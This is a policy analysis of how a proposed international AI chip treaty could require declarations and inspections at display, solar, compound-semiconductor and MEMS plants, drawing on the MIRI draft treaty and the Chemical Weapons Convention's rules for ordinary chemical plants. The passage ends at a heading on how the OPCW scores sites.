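# Declaration and inspection duties for display, solar, compound-semiconductor and MEMS plants in an AI chip treaty

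## What a chip-monitoring treaty would watch, and why other factories come into it

An AI chip treaty is a proposed kind of international agreement that would limit how much computing power goes into artificial intelligence by monitoring hardware. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised, expensive processors that very few factories can make, so governments that could account for the processors would have a fair idea of who could train what. No such treaty exists, but researchers have published several designs, including a full draft with articles on factories, inspections and withdrawal.

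An AI chip here means a processor for training or running large AI models, made with the most advanced logic processes and packaged with high-bandwidth memory. A logic fab is a factory that makes processors on silicon wafers. Any treaty would start with the logic fabs that make AI chips, but other industries use some of the same machines and the same sort of building. Their factories, called adjacent plants here, make flat-panel displays, solar cells, compound semiconductors, LEDs and micro-electromechanical systems (MEMS, which are microscopic moving parts in silicon) rather than processors. They are similar enough to logic fabs that a state wanting to make chips secretly might hide a production line in one or buy machines in its name.

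So the treaty's drafters have to decide whether a state must declare its adjacent plants and whether inspectors may enter them without a specific suspicion. Chemical weapons negotiators faced much the same problem with ordinary chemical plants, and they required states to declare many sites that had never made a weapons chemical.

### From wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The fab builds transistors and wiring on it one layer at a time by repeating a short cycle. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern by shining light through a patterned mask, or reflecting it off one, to change parts of the resist. A chemical bath washes some of the resist away, and etching tools cut the film where it is uncovered. In between, other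 machines implant charged atoms to change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result. An advanced processor goes through over a thousand operations and spends around three months in the fab.

Lithography determines how small a chip's features can be, and it is the step with the scarcest equipment. The finest layers of a current AI chip normally need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

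An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with memory that the die can access very quickly. Other factories make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. A packaging plant then mounts the logic die and several memory stacks side by side on a common base, often a piece of patterned silicon. After the packages are tested, other firms assemble them into servers.

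Several of these steps depend on a handful of companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of late 2025, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricated around 90 percent of the most advanced logic, and two or three companies dominated HBM. Most AI chips came from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants supported. The paper therefore suggests that monitoring start with HBM production, logic fabrication, everything downstream of those (packaging, testing, server assembly), and key inputs such as EUV machines.

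China's emerging domestic supply chain is an acknowledged caveat to tracking EUV machines, and a bigger one than the acknowledgement suggests. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class processors without EUV by exposing the same layer several times on older deep-ultraviolet machines, though this costs more and wastes more wafers. Inspectors who tracked every EUV machine in the world would still miss a fab of this type, and deep-ultraviolet machines are far more numerous.

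A hidden production line could also be small. The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022, and would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little below what leading open models used in 2025. According to the draft's table, a thousand H100s could reach that limit in under twelve days. An H100 die covers about 814 square millimetres, so one wafer holds roughly sixty. Even if half of them fail, a thousand good dies would take fewer than forty wafers, while a big logic fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month. A hidden line with worse machines would need more wafers, perhaps many times more, for the same computing power, but that would still be few compared with an ordinary factory's output.

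### What the adjacent plants make

A display plant makes screens for televisions, monitors and phones. It builds a grid of thin-film transistors on glass sheets, some about three metres on a side, using the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching as a logic fab. Its lithography machines print lines a micrometre or more wide, about a hundred times wider than the finest lines on an AI chip.

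Solar plants turn silicon wafers into cells that produce electricity. They share crystal growing, wafer slicing, doping and film deposition with the chip industry. Most screen-print their metal contacts and need no fine lithography.

Compound-semiconductor plants make radio amplifiers, lasers and the power switches in electric cars from materials such as gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and silicon carbide. They grow crystal films on a wafer, then pattern, etch and implant it as a logic fab would, but on smaller wafers and at coarser resolution. LED plants are the high-volume branch of this industry. They grow gallium nitride, usually on sapphire, in reactors that logic fabs hardly use, and their lithography is undemanding.

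MEMS plants make accelerometers, microphones and pressure sensors. They run silicon wafers through the cycle of deposition, lithography and etching, often in former logic fabs. They also etch deep, narrow holes into silicon, which makers of memory stacks need for their vertical wires.

None of these plants could print the logic die of a current AI chip with the lithography machines they normally own, but they raise three indirect concerns. A clean room with its air handling, ultrapure water and gas supply can house different machines from the ones it was designed for. An order for deposition or etching tools looks unremarkable when it comes from a solar or sensor company. AI chips also need packaging, which is done at micrometre scale, and display and MEMS plants already work at that scale. The importance of each concern varies a lot by industry.

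### Declarations and inspections

Arms-control treaties use fairly settled terms for reporting and inspection. A declaration is a state's formal report to the treaty body of the sites and activities the treaty covers. A trigger is the fact that makes a site declarable, such as output above a threshold or possession of a listed machine. Inspectors may then visit declared sites in routine inspections, which require no suspicion of a violation. A spot check is a visit to a site that the treaty body draws at random from a list, often with some sites more likely to be drawn than others.

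In a challenge inspection, a state that suspects a violation requests a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. Managed access rules let the inspected side protect its secrets during any inspection while still answering the inspectors' question. A plant manager might cover a machine, blank the screens in a control room, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them.

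For adjacent plants, the choice of category affects how inspectors can find a hidden AI chip line. If a state has declared that a display plant makes only displays, an AI chip line inside it makes the declaration false. That is a violation, and a spot check can expose it without a prior accusation. If the plant is outside the declaration system, inspectors can reach it only by challenge, which requires someone to have grounds for suspicion and be willing to act on them.

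### The MIRI draft, clause by clause

The most detailed draft, published in November 2025, is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, halt large AI training runs, and gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would oversee a Coalition Technical Body, which would handle daily operations.

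The first paragraph of Article VI, on chip production, has the Technical Body coordinate the monitoring of production facilities and key inputs, to track every new AI chip until it is in a declared cluster and to prevent unmonitored supply chains. Monitoring starts at fabrication and covers HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. It applies to facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". Whether adjacent plants are covered depends on how "potentially producing" is read. It could mean only logic fabs able to switch products within a month, or it could extend to a MEMS plant with a good etching line. Scher and colleagues leave the definitions and monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

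Article VI does not require states to declare their factories, although they must hand over a register of their chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The phrase "determined to be" also leaves open who decides. The lack of a factory register does little harm today because a few well-known plants make nearly all AI chips, but it would matter much more for lesser-known factories.

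Paragraph 2 stops AI chip production wherever tracking is not feasible or not in place. Paragraph 3 ends the monitoring requirement for a facility if its owner closes or repurposes it under satisfactory oversight. Some old logic fabs become MEMS or power-device plants, so this clause would move some buildings with chip-grade clean rooms from the monitored category into the adjacent one, and the article does not provide for lighter monitoring afterwards. A short period of spot checks after conversion would be a simple fix.

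Paragraphs 4 to 6 control sales. AI chips may move between member states with a presumption of approval. Each transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between members, needs the consensus of the Executive Council, because a factory keeps producing for years and a state might build one up and then withdraw from the treaty. For other advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, the draft restricts only sales to non-members.

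These rules could cover adjacent plants, presumably by accident. Article II defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, and its examples include lithography, deposition, etching and measuring tools. Many models of deposition and etching tool are used in several industries. Unless the missing annex lists specific machines, a solar company's purchase order could go to the Executive Council, where either Washington or Beijing could block it.

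The draft also has a gap in the opposite direction. Article II counts a chip as advanced only if it was made on a process of 28 nanometres or finer, and it treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. The production rules would therefore not cover a crude accelerator from a 45- or 65-nanometre line, which is about the most one could expect from a converted adjacent plant. The draft would probably still catch a large cluster of such chips, because its preferred measure of a cluster is total computing capacity, but inspectors would be looking for the computers rather than the factory.

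Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to cap annual AI chip production so that no state builds up spare capacity for a quick breakout. The cap does not limit capacity in other industries' plants.

For sites outside the monitored set, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and, under Article X, challenge inspections. Any member with credible information can request one. The inspected state must grant access within 24 hours of the Council's call, and until then officials of another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country receives at most 20 such inspections a year. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the team.

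The weak point of challenge inspections is approval, which requires consensus in the Executive Council. China and the United States each hold a seat, so as the clause stands either could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues say they modelled the mechanism, the council can stop a challenge inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it. If the 20 annual inspections also had to cover suspected data centres, few would remain for display and solar factories.

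The draft would also require the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support their own verification. Article X obliges it to protect commercial secrets, and challenge inspectors may report only what is pertinent. But a Chinese display maker that shared its process data with the Technical Body would in effect be sharing them with Washington, and an American power-chip maker would have the same problem with Beijing. Chinese and American companies in these industries compete directly, so managed access would matter more to them than to a data-centre operator, but the draft has few provisions on it for factories.

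Taiwan needs a special arrangement because TSMC is there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest that it could open its chip sector to routine and challenge inspections in a similar way.

The draft mostly relies on precedent to explain how monitoring would work inside a fab. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let inspectors stationed at the gates of a former missile factory weigh or even X-ray outgoing vehicles for thirteen years. Gate inspections would be harder to apply to chips, because a hundred processor dies would fit in a briefcase. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, but a few paragraphs later they call AI chips easy to distinguish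 by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits. Both can be true, because the memory stacks are easy to see on a finished package, while a bare die or half-processed wafer is hard to identify without the design files or a microscope.

That difference matters for their fallback. They write that if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the alternative would be to ban all production of new AI chips. The website If Anyone Builds It, which carries the same draft in treaty form, includes the fallback in nearly identical words. The ban would lower the risk of diversion but give up whatever useful work the new chips would have done. Some monitoring would continue, to confirm that fabs have closed or make only non-AI chips.

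A ban on AI chips would change the inspectors' task. Under a monitoring regime they follow known products out of known plants, but a ban would leave no legal output to follow, so they would have to establish that no site capable of making the chips was doing so. They would have to select sites by capability, and it is hard to separate a smartphone-chip fab from a plant that could become one with a few more machines. A hidden production line would also be more valuable because there would be no legal source of chips. The case for covering adjacent plants is therefore strongest under a ban, even though this fallback looks simpler on paper.

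The draft does not mention display, solar, compound-semiconductor, LED or MEMS plants. Other industries come up only as possible hiding places for data centres. An appendix proposes that authorities look into sites with anomalously high power use, and raises the possibility of inspecting all aluminium smelters in case someone has secretly refitted one as a data centre. The draft therefore accepts the principle of inspecting an unrelated industry because it shares a physical feature with a prohibited site. In this case the feature is high electricity use, and satellites can see the transmission lines. A small chip line in a display plant would give no such signal, because the plant already has a large power supply, chemical deliveries and a clean room.

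### Other proposals

Earlier work mentioned factory inspections without going into detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), now mostly of historical interest, reviews ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. One is inspecting semiconductor manufacturing facilities, which the paper groups with inspections of data centres and AI developers as methods that need the suspected state's consent.

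Scher and colleagues cite three other works for their scheme of locating existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart, which Scher and colleagues date to November 2024. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification: one of security features built into the chips, two of separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. All six concern chips and staff that inspectors already know about or that someone is prepared to report, so the plan is for data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack and colleagues from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, covers the more general question of which AI agreements states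 could check.

The newest proposal, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), starts with who carries out inspections. It uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two sides inspect each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties use the staff of an international institution in 47.4 percent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

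They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own organisation, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and especially on how the OPCW deals with industry. It would have three layers. A monitoring network would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. On-site inspectors would follow up anomalies and requests from member states, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. The third layer would be challenge inspections, triggered automatically by an anomaly in computing activity so that no state would have to make the accusation. They propose this because challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the suspected violator has a great power behind it.

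The Uppsala proposal is a good answer to the veto problem in the MIRI draft for data centres, but it helps less with factories. A hidden chip line does no computing until its chips are plugged in somewhere, so the automatic trigger would fire late, if at all. Export data might give an earlier sign, such as a sensor company importing more etching tools than its sales could explain. But the data cover only machines that cross a border, and China increasingly buys such machines at home. The proposal does not include chip factories or adjacent plants among the sites to inspect.

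The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, by the count of Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. These figures are useful when deciding whether to add whole industries to a list. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect pay to be a problem in recruiting inspectors, since an IAEA or OPCW inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 or several times that. Inspectors who can recognise an etching line in a solar plant would probably come from the equipment trade instead, and may be easier to hire.

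### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed a treaty of this kind. The nearest thing is a dialogue between the United States and China, which announced regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two official texts, which match closely except that the American side prefers the term "super intelligence".

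US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, alongside the alert channel for serious incidents. He did not mention limits on computing power or monitoring of chips or factories.

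The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of the technology and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview he confirmed that Washington will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open after the meeting. The two countries are therefore discussing chips as something one side withholds from the other, which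 is an awkward starting point for asking China to open its display and solar plants to inspectors.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department for AI, as *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published his own outline for legislation on 30 November, with mandatory risk assessments and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model may help build its successor. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes both plans, which are for American law.

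Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to their proposed agreement. The second stage includes secure communication channels between Washington and Beijing, and negotiations on monitoring chip production begin in the third.

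## The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its negotiators had to decide how to treat the many harmless factories with equipment that could make poison gas, and the AI treaty drafts leave a similar question open. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step.

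Governments negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of about forty states in Geneva, and sorted dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers mustard gas, nerve agents such as sarin, and their last-stage ingredients, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a chemical weapon in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

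The treaty's schedules, or lists of chemicals, cover only plants that handle the listed chemicals. A dye or medicine factory that has never handled a scheduled chemical may still own reactors that could produce sarin. The negotiators therefore added a fourth group, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), in Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the American government's paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, these plants make no scheduled chemicals now but could, because their products are similar to scheduled chemicals.

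| Group | Yearly output that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | any declared facility | 24 hours before the team enters the country | no limit |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPFs | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Adjacent plants are in a similar position to OCPFs, but one difference helps inspectors. Some OCPFs could make a banned chemical in their existing reactors, whereas a display or solar plant would first have to bring in other lithography machines to make AI chips, and inspectors can look for those.

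### Who wanted the fourth group

The chemical industry proposed the widest version of the idea. In June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 percent of American chemical capacity, and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to open every plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients to randomised inspections. Most plants that made the dual-use chemicals were in Western countries, so a treaty covering only those plants would have sent most of the inspectors to Western companies. A wider pool would spread the visits more fairly, make a visit to any one plant unlikely, and discourage governments from using an ordinary plant for weapons. The companies made their support conditional on inspection rules that protected their legitimate business interests.

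The chemical manufacturers' association began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978 because its members no longer made them, preferred helping to write a treaty to having one imposed on them, and could see after napalm and Agent Orange that opposing a ban would hurt their reputation. In 1989 a conference in Canberra brought diplomats together with representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical capacity. The industry forum that came out of it met regularly in Geneva and helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

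Governments narrowed the proposal. The United States favoured it at first, then realised that it would allow routine international visits to some sensitive military sites that made or stored controlled chemicals. Some developing countries feared for their young chemical industries. Others doubted they could identify all the plants it covered.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the chairman of the negotiating committee, labels the competing positions on ordinary chemical plants "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow", and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". The chairman concluded that nobody could settle the practical questions in advance, but that choosing the lowest common denominator would harm the treaty. His draft gave a broad set of plants a light duty to declare and postponed the inspections. Some practical testing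 had already taken place. A Conference on Disarmament document list shows that in February 1992 Australia submitted one paper on a trial inspection of a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility" and another on a survey of its chemical industry.

Drafters of a chip treaty should not count on the same help from industry. The chemical companies proposed covering a wide range of plants because that moved inspections away from their own. In a chip treaty, wide coverage would raise China's share of inspections, because TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced logic while China has much of the world's display and solar capacity. Chinese panel makers therefore have no obvious reason to ask for it.

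### What makes a plant declarable

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, includes Part IX. Under one of Part IX's two triggers, a state must list every plant site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals" in the previous calendar year. The term covers nearly every identifiable carbon compound except carbon oxides, carbon sulfides and metal carbonates. The 200 tonnes are a total for the site, so ten workshops making 25 tonnes each would exceed the threshold. For a display plant, the equivalent would be the total area of glass processed in a year across all its lines.

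The other trigger is stricter and applies to single plants within a site. If one plant made more than 30 tonnes of an unscheduled chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the state must list the site whatever its total output. Nerve agents and mustard gas are built around these elements, so a plant that works with them is closer to being able to make a weapon. Inspectors may visit only above 200 tonnes, so the lower threshold puts smaller plants on the list without opening them to routine visits. The American commentary calls it a confidence-building measure. A chip treaty could likewise set a lower threshold for the processes closest to AI chips, such as deep silicon etching at MEMS plants.

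Both triggers measure what a site made last year, which for chemicals is a fairly good proxy for what its equipment could make. But a site that stops production drops off the list the following year. This would be a serious flaw in a chip treaty, because a shut solar or display factory with a working clean room would be an attractive place to hide a chip production line. The treaty would need at least one trigger that still applies after a shutdown, such as possession of a listed machine or a clean room above a certain size.

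Part IX exempts sites that made only hydrocarbons (compounds of only carbon and hydrogen) or only explosives. This covers oil refineries, much of the petrochemical industry, and munitions and rocket-fuel plants. The American commentary justifies the exemption because these plants are poorly suited to chemical weapons work, and the Office of Technology Assessment adds that other regulations already cover explosives. The exemption applies only to sites that make these products "exclusively", so a refinery that also synthesised 300 tonnes of methanol would have to be listed. The obvious exemption in a chip treaty would be solar factories that only assemble bought-in cells into panels, because they do not process wafers.

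The fourth group is by far the largest. The Office of Technology Assessment reported preliminary estimates that the United States had 200 to 300 plants above the Schedule 2 thresholds, about 1,000 above the Schedule 3 threshold, and at least 10,000 above the threshold for discrete organic chemicals. Many of their owners did not know the treaty applied to them. When the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties in early 1993, 110 companies attended.

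Several governments worried that an incomplete list would put them in breach of the treaty. Part IX therefore lets a state ask the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's professional staff, for help compiling its list, and the two resolve questions about its completeness by consulting each other. Other states can still request a challenge inspection over a missing site. A chip treaty would need the same leniency for small LED and sensor firms, at least in the first years.

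### How little a declaration contains

States must send the list within 30 days of joining and update it within 90 days of the start of each year. For each site, the list gives its name, its owner or operator, its address, its main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and a production range (under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes). For sites with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine plants, it also gives the number of those plants and a production range for each.

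An entry can describe a site's main activities in terms as general as "detergents". Unlike a Schedule 3 declaration, it does not name the chemicals, and it does not describe the equipment. The UK government's guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* warns British companies that inspectors will arrive with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes. Other member states can get the lists on request, which does companies little harm because a trade directory has most of the same information.

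A phone-screen factory's entry would give its name, owner and address, its main activity ("display panels"), the number of production lines and a range for glass area. It could be finished in an afternoon. But because the entry has to cover only "main activities", a large display plant could leave out a small chip line without making its entry false. If drafters want that omission to count as a false declaration, each entry should also state that the site makes no AI chips, logic dies or high-bandwidth memory.

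### The inspection cap

The Technical Secretariat picks sites by a weighted random draw, and no site can receive more than two of these inspections in a year. There is also a limit for each country, which covers Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together. It is three plus 5 percent of all the sites the country has declared in those two groups, or 20, whichever is lower. For *N* declared sites the yearly maximum is therefore

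min(3 + 0.05*N*, 20).

The two figures meet where 3 + 0.05*N* = 20, which gives *N* = 17 / 0.05 = 340.

| Declared sites | 3 + 5% | Most inspections a year | Share of sites visited at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 200 | 13 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 103 | 20 | 1% |

According to the American commentary, the formula was meant to balance countries with small and large chemical industries. A country with a handful of plants still has to accept a few visits a year, and a country with thousands never receives more than 20. As a result, coverage of the biggest industries is thin. Even if all 10,000 American plants in the 1993 estimate had been grouped ten to a site, there would have been 1,000 sites, and each could have been visited only once every fifty years on average.

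The cap also gives a government with something to hide a reason to declare many sites. Up to 340 sites, each new entry adds a twentieth of an inspection a year. Beyond that, new entries add no inspections and lower the odds of inspection for every site already on the list. Weighting the selection towards riskier sites reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Applied to chips, the rule would give a country with 340 adjacent plants and a country with 3,000 the same 20 visits a year.

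### Notice, time and access

The state must receive notice of an inspection at least 120 hours before the team reaches the plant, compared with 48 hours for Schedule 2 plants. The inspection can last at most 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The American commentary attributes these lighter terms to the lower risk at these plants and the wish to disturb industry as little as possible. With five days' notice, a display plant could clear away half-finished wafers and dies, but it would struggle to disconnect and remove a modern lithography machine. Chip inspectors would therefore do best to look for equipment and treat the absence of wafers as weak evidence of compliance. One day would be tight for inspecting a large panel factory, but enough to walk through its clean rooms.

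The inspection team checks that the site's activities match the declaration, and in particular checks for the absence of any Schedule 1 chemical, "especially its production". It does not have to work out what the plant makes and for whom. A team at a sensor factory would similarly confirm that nobody there is making AI chips, their dies or their memory stacks, without studying how the sensors work.

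Inspectors have less access to ordinary plants than to plants making scheduled chemicals. At a Schedule 3 plant, the treaty lists the areas inspectors may see, including the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste system. Part IX has no such list for ordinary plants. The inspected state can manage access throughout the declared plants, and inspectors see records only if both sides agree that the records would help. Inspectors may take samples, but they need the state's consent to send one to an outside laboratory. Managed access at an adjacent plant could let a company cover its process settings while showing inspectors each machine's maker and model.

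The rules are weakest for the rest of the site. If inspectors want to enter a building outside the declared plants to clear up an ambiguity, they must agree with the state on the extent of access. The American commentary says this obliges the state to do less than managed access does. If a chip treaty copied the rule, inspectors could tour the panel line, where a violator is unlikely to hide anything, but would need the state's agreement to enter other buildings. It would make more sense to extend managed access to every clean room on the site.

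Part IX also does not require a facility agreement (a negotiated document that sets out how inspectors will work at a particular plant) unless the inspected state asks for one. A chip treaty would need the same rule because there are thousands of adjacent plants.

### A day at the plant

The UK guide describes the procedure from the company's side. The national authority phones the company as soon as the OPCW gives notice. Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. In Britain, two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down escort them. At the airport, the escorts check the inspectors' mandate, compare their sealed equipment with an approved list, and then take the inspectors to the plant.

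The visit starts with a briefing by the company. The treaty allows three hours for this, but one is usually enough. The OPCW recommends a site plan showing the declared plants, shared facilities such as laboratories and waste treatment, and any other companies inside the same fence. It also suggests describing each plant's reactions, its construction materials, and whether it runs continuously or in batches. The inspectors may then tour the site, and they agree a plan for the rest of the day. A chip inspector would want a floor plan of every clean room, showing the production lines and any space let to another company.

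The physical inspection comes next. It typically covers control rooms, pilot plants, disused plants, warehouses, waste treatment and laboratories, as well as the first-aid room, the fire station and the security office. The inspectors do not operate any equipment. According to the UK government's checklist, they ask about corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing, and the medicines and medical training on site. An ordinary plant may have some of these for good reasons, but a plant making nerve agent would need most of them. In a panel or solar factory, the comparable signs would be finer lithography or a cleaner room than the product requires, and carriers for 300-millimetre wafers where the products are made on glass.

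In the paperwork stage, inspectors compare the declared output with the previous year's production records and batch logs. They check a list of all chemicals on the site for scheduled ones, and may ask for waste analyses. At an adjacent plant, purchase records for wafers, light-sensitive resist and masks would serve the same purpose, and the machine makers' service records would show which tools had been installed and when.

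The inspectors draft their report on site within 24 hours of finishing. The template, printed in the UK guide, lists each declared item next to what the team verified. Small mismatches, such as a wrong address or product code, are common at OCPFs, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. More serious errors are recorded as an "issue requiring further attention". If missing records or denied access kept the team from reaching a conclusion, it can record an "uncertainty", which is very rare and attracts a lot of attention from member states. In Britain the company may also face prosecution. A chip treaty would need an equivalent category for cases such as an inspector being kept out of one bay of a MEMS plant. Otherwise a company could refuse access and still get a clean report.

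### Declarations first, inspections in the fourth year

States had to submit their OCPF lists from the start, but inspections of these plants could begin only in 2000, the fourth year after the treaty took effect. The delay gave states time to complete their lists and inspectors time to deal with riskier plants first. Under Part IX, inspections would begin automatically unless the member states, meeting in the third year with a report on experience so far, decided otherwise. A chip treaty could collect lists of adjacent plants at once and start spot checks three years later unless its members voted to stop them.

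The negotiators also scheduled a review of the whole industry regime for the first special session of the member states. The OPCW's consolidated edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the changes that members made up to 2020, and none of them amends Part IX.

### Challenge inspections under the Convention

The Convention also allows challenge inspections alongside those under Part IX. The requesting state can withhold the location until shortly before the team travels, so the inspected state gets only 12 hours' notice of it. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The team includes no nationals of either state and can spend up to 84 hours on the site.

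The inspected state can still gain time. If it objects to the boundary that the requesting state has drawn around the site, it can propose a wider one, and the talks can last up to 108 hours after the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, the inspected state must start recording the vehicles that leave. When the inspectors reach the boundary, they take over and may check outgoing traffic, except for people and their personal vehicles. This exception, which the MIRI draft does not make, would work poorly for chips because they are easy to carry out.

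For a challenge inspection, OCPFs count as undeclared sites even though they are on the list. The state has 36 hours rather than 24 to bring the team to the boundary, and it can contest where the boundary runs. It cannot do so at a declared Schedule 2 or 3 plant if the requested boundary stays within the declared one. Being on the list does help other states identify a site they may want to challenge. A chip treaty could use the declared outline of an adjacent plant as the boundary, to avoid negotiating one.

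The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1993 that routine visits would largely remove the need for challenge inspections at commercial plants, since governments would be unlikely to "waste" one on a declared site. According to the UK guide, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection anywhere. Some governments have practised for them with the OPCW, but the convention has relied on routine visits alone at ordinary chemical plants. A chip treaty on the same pattern would probably have to rely on spot checks alone at display and solar plants.

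## How those chemical plants are chosen for inspection, and what happens in China

Part IX lists three factors for weighting the random selection of ordinary chemical plants for inspection: a fair geographical spread of inspections, what the OPCW's Technical Secretariat knows about each site, and proposals by member states. The states have never agreed on how to use their proposals, so the Secretariat weighs only geography and its own information, a method it has called interim since 2007.

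A treaty that listed display, solar and sensor plants would need a similar draw, because inspectors could not visit every plant. Its drafters would probably face the same dispute, in which some governments want inspectors at the plants that could most easily be used to break the rules, while others care more about how visits are divided among countries.

### From drawing states to drawing sites

When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat randomly selected a state, with every state equally likely, and then a plant site within it (Gulay and Forman, 2015, *Data Analytics and the CWC*). A state with one declarable plant was therefore as likely to be selected as a state with a thousand, so its plant could expect about a thousand times as many inspections as any one plant in the larger state, up to the limit of two a year.

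From 2008 the Secretariat selected plant sites directly. A site's chance of selection depended on how many sites its state had declared and on a relevance score called A14, which the Secretariat developed in 2000.

Member states still wanted inspectors to spend more of their time at plants that mattered, and said so at their review conference in 2008 and in the Executive Council in 2010. In 2011 two ambassadors leading the talks recommended a better-targeted draw, provided states would not have to declare anything extra. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) turned this recommendation into the method that took effect in January 2012. The new method revised the score, now called A15, and sorted the sites into pools before the draw.

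### How the Secretariat scores a site

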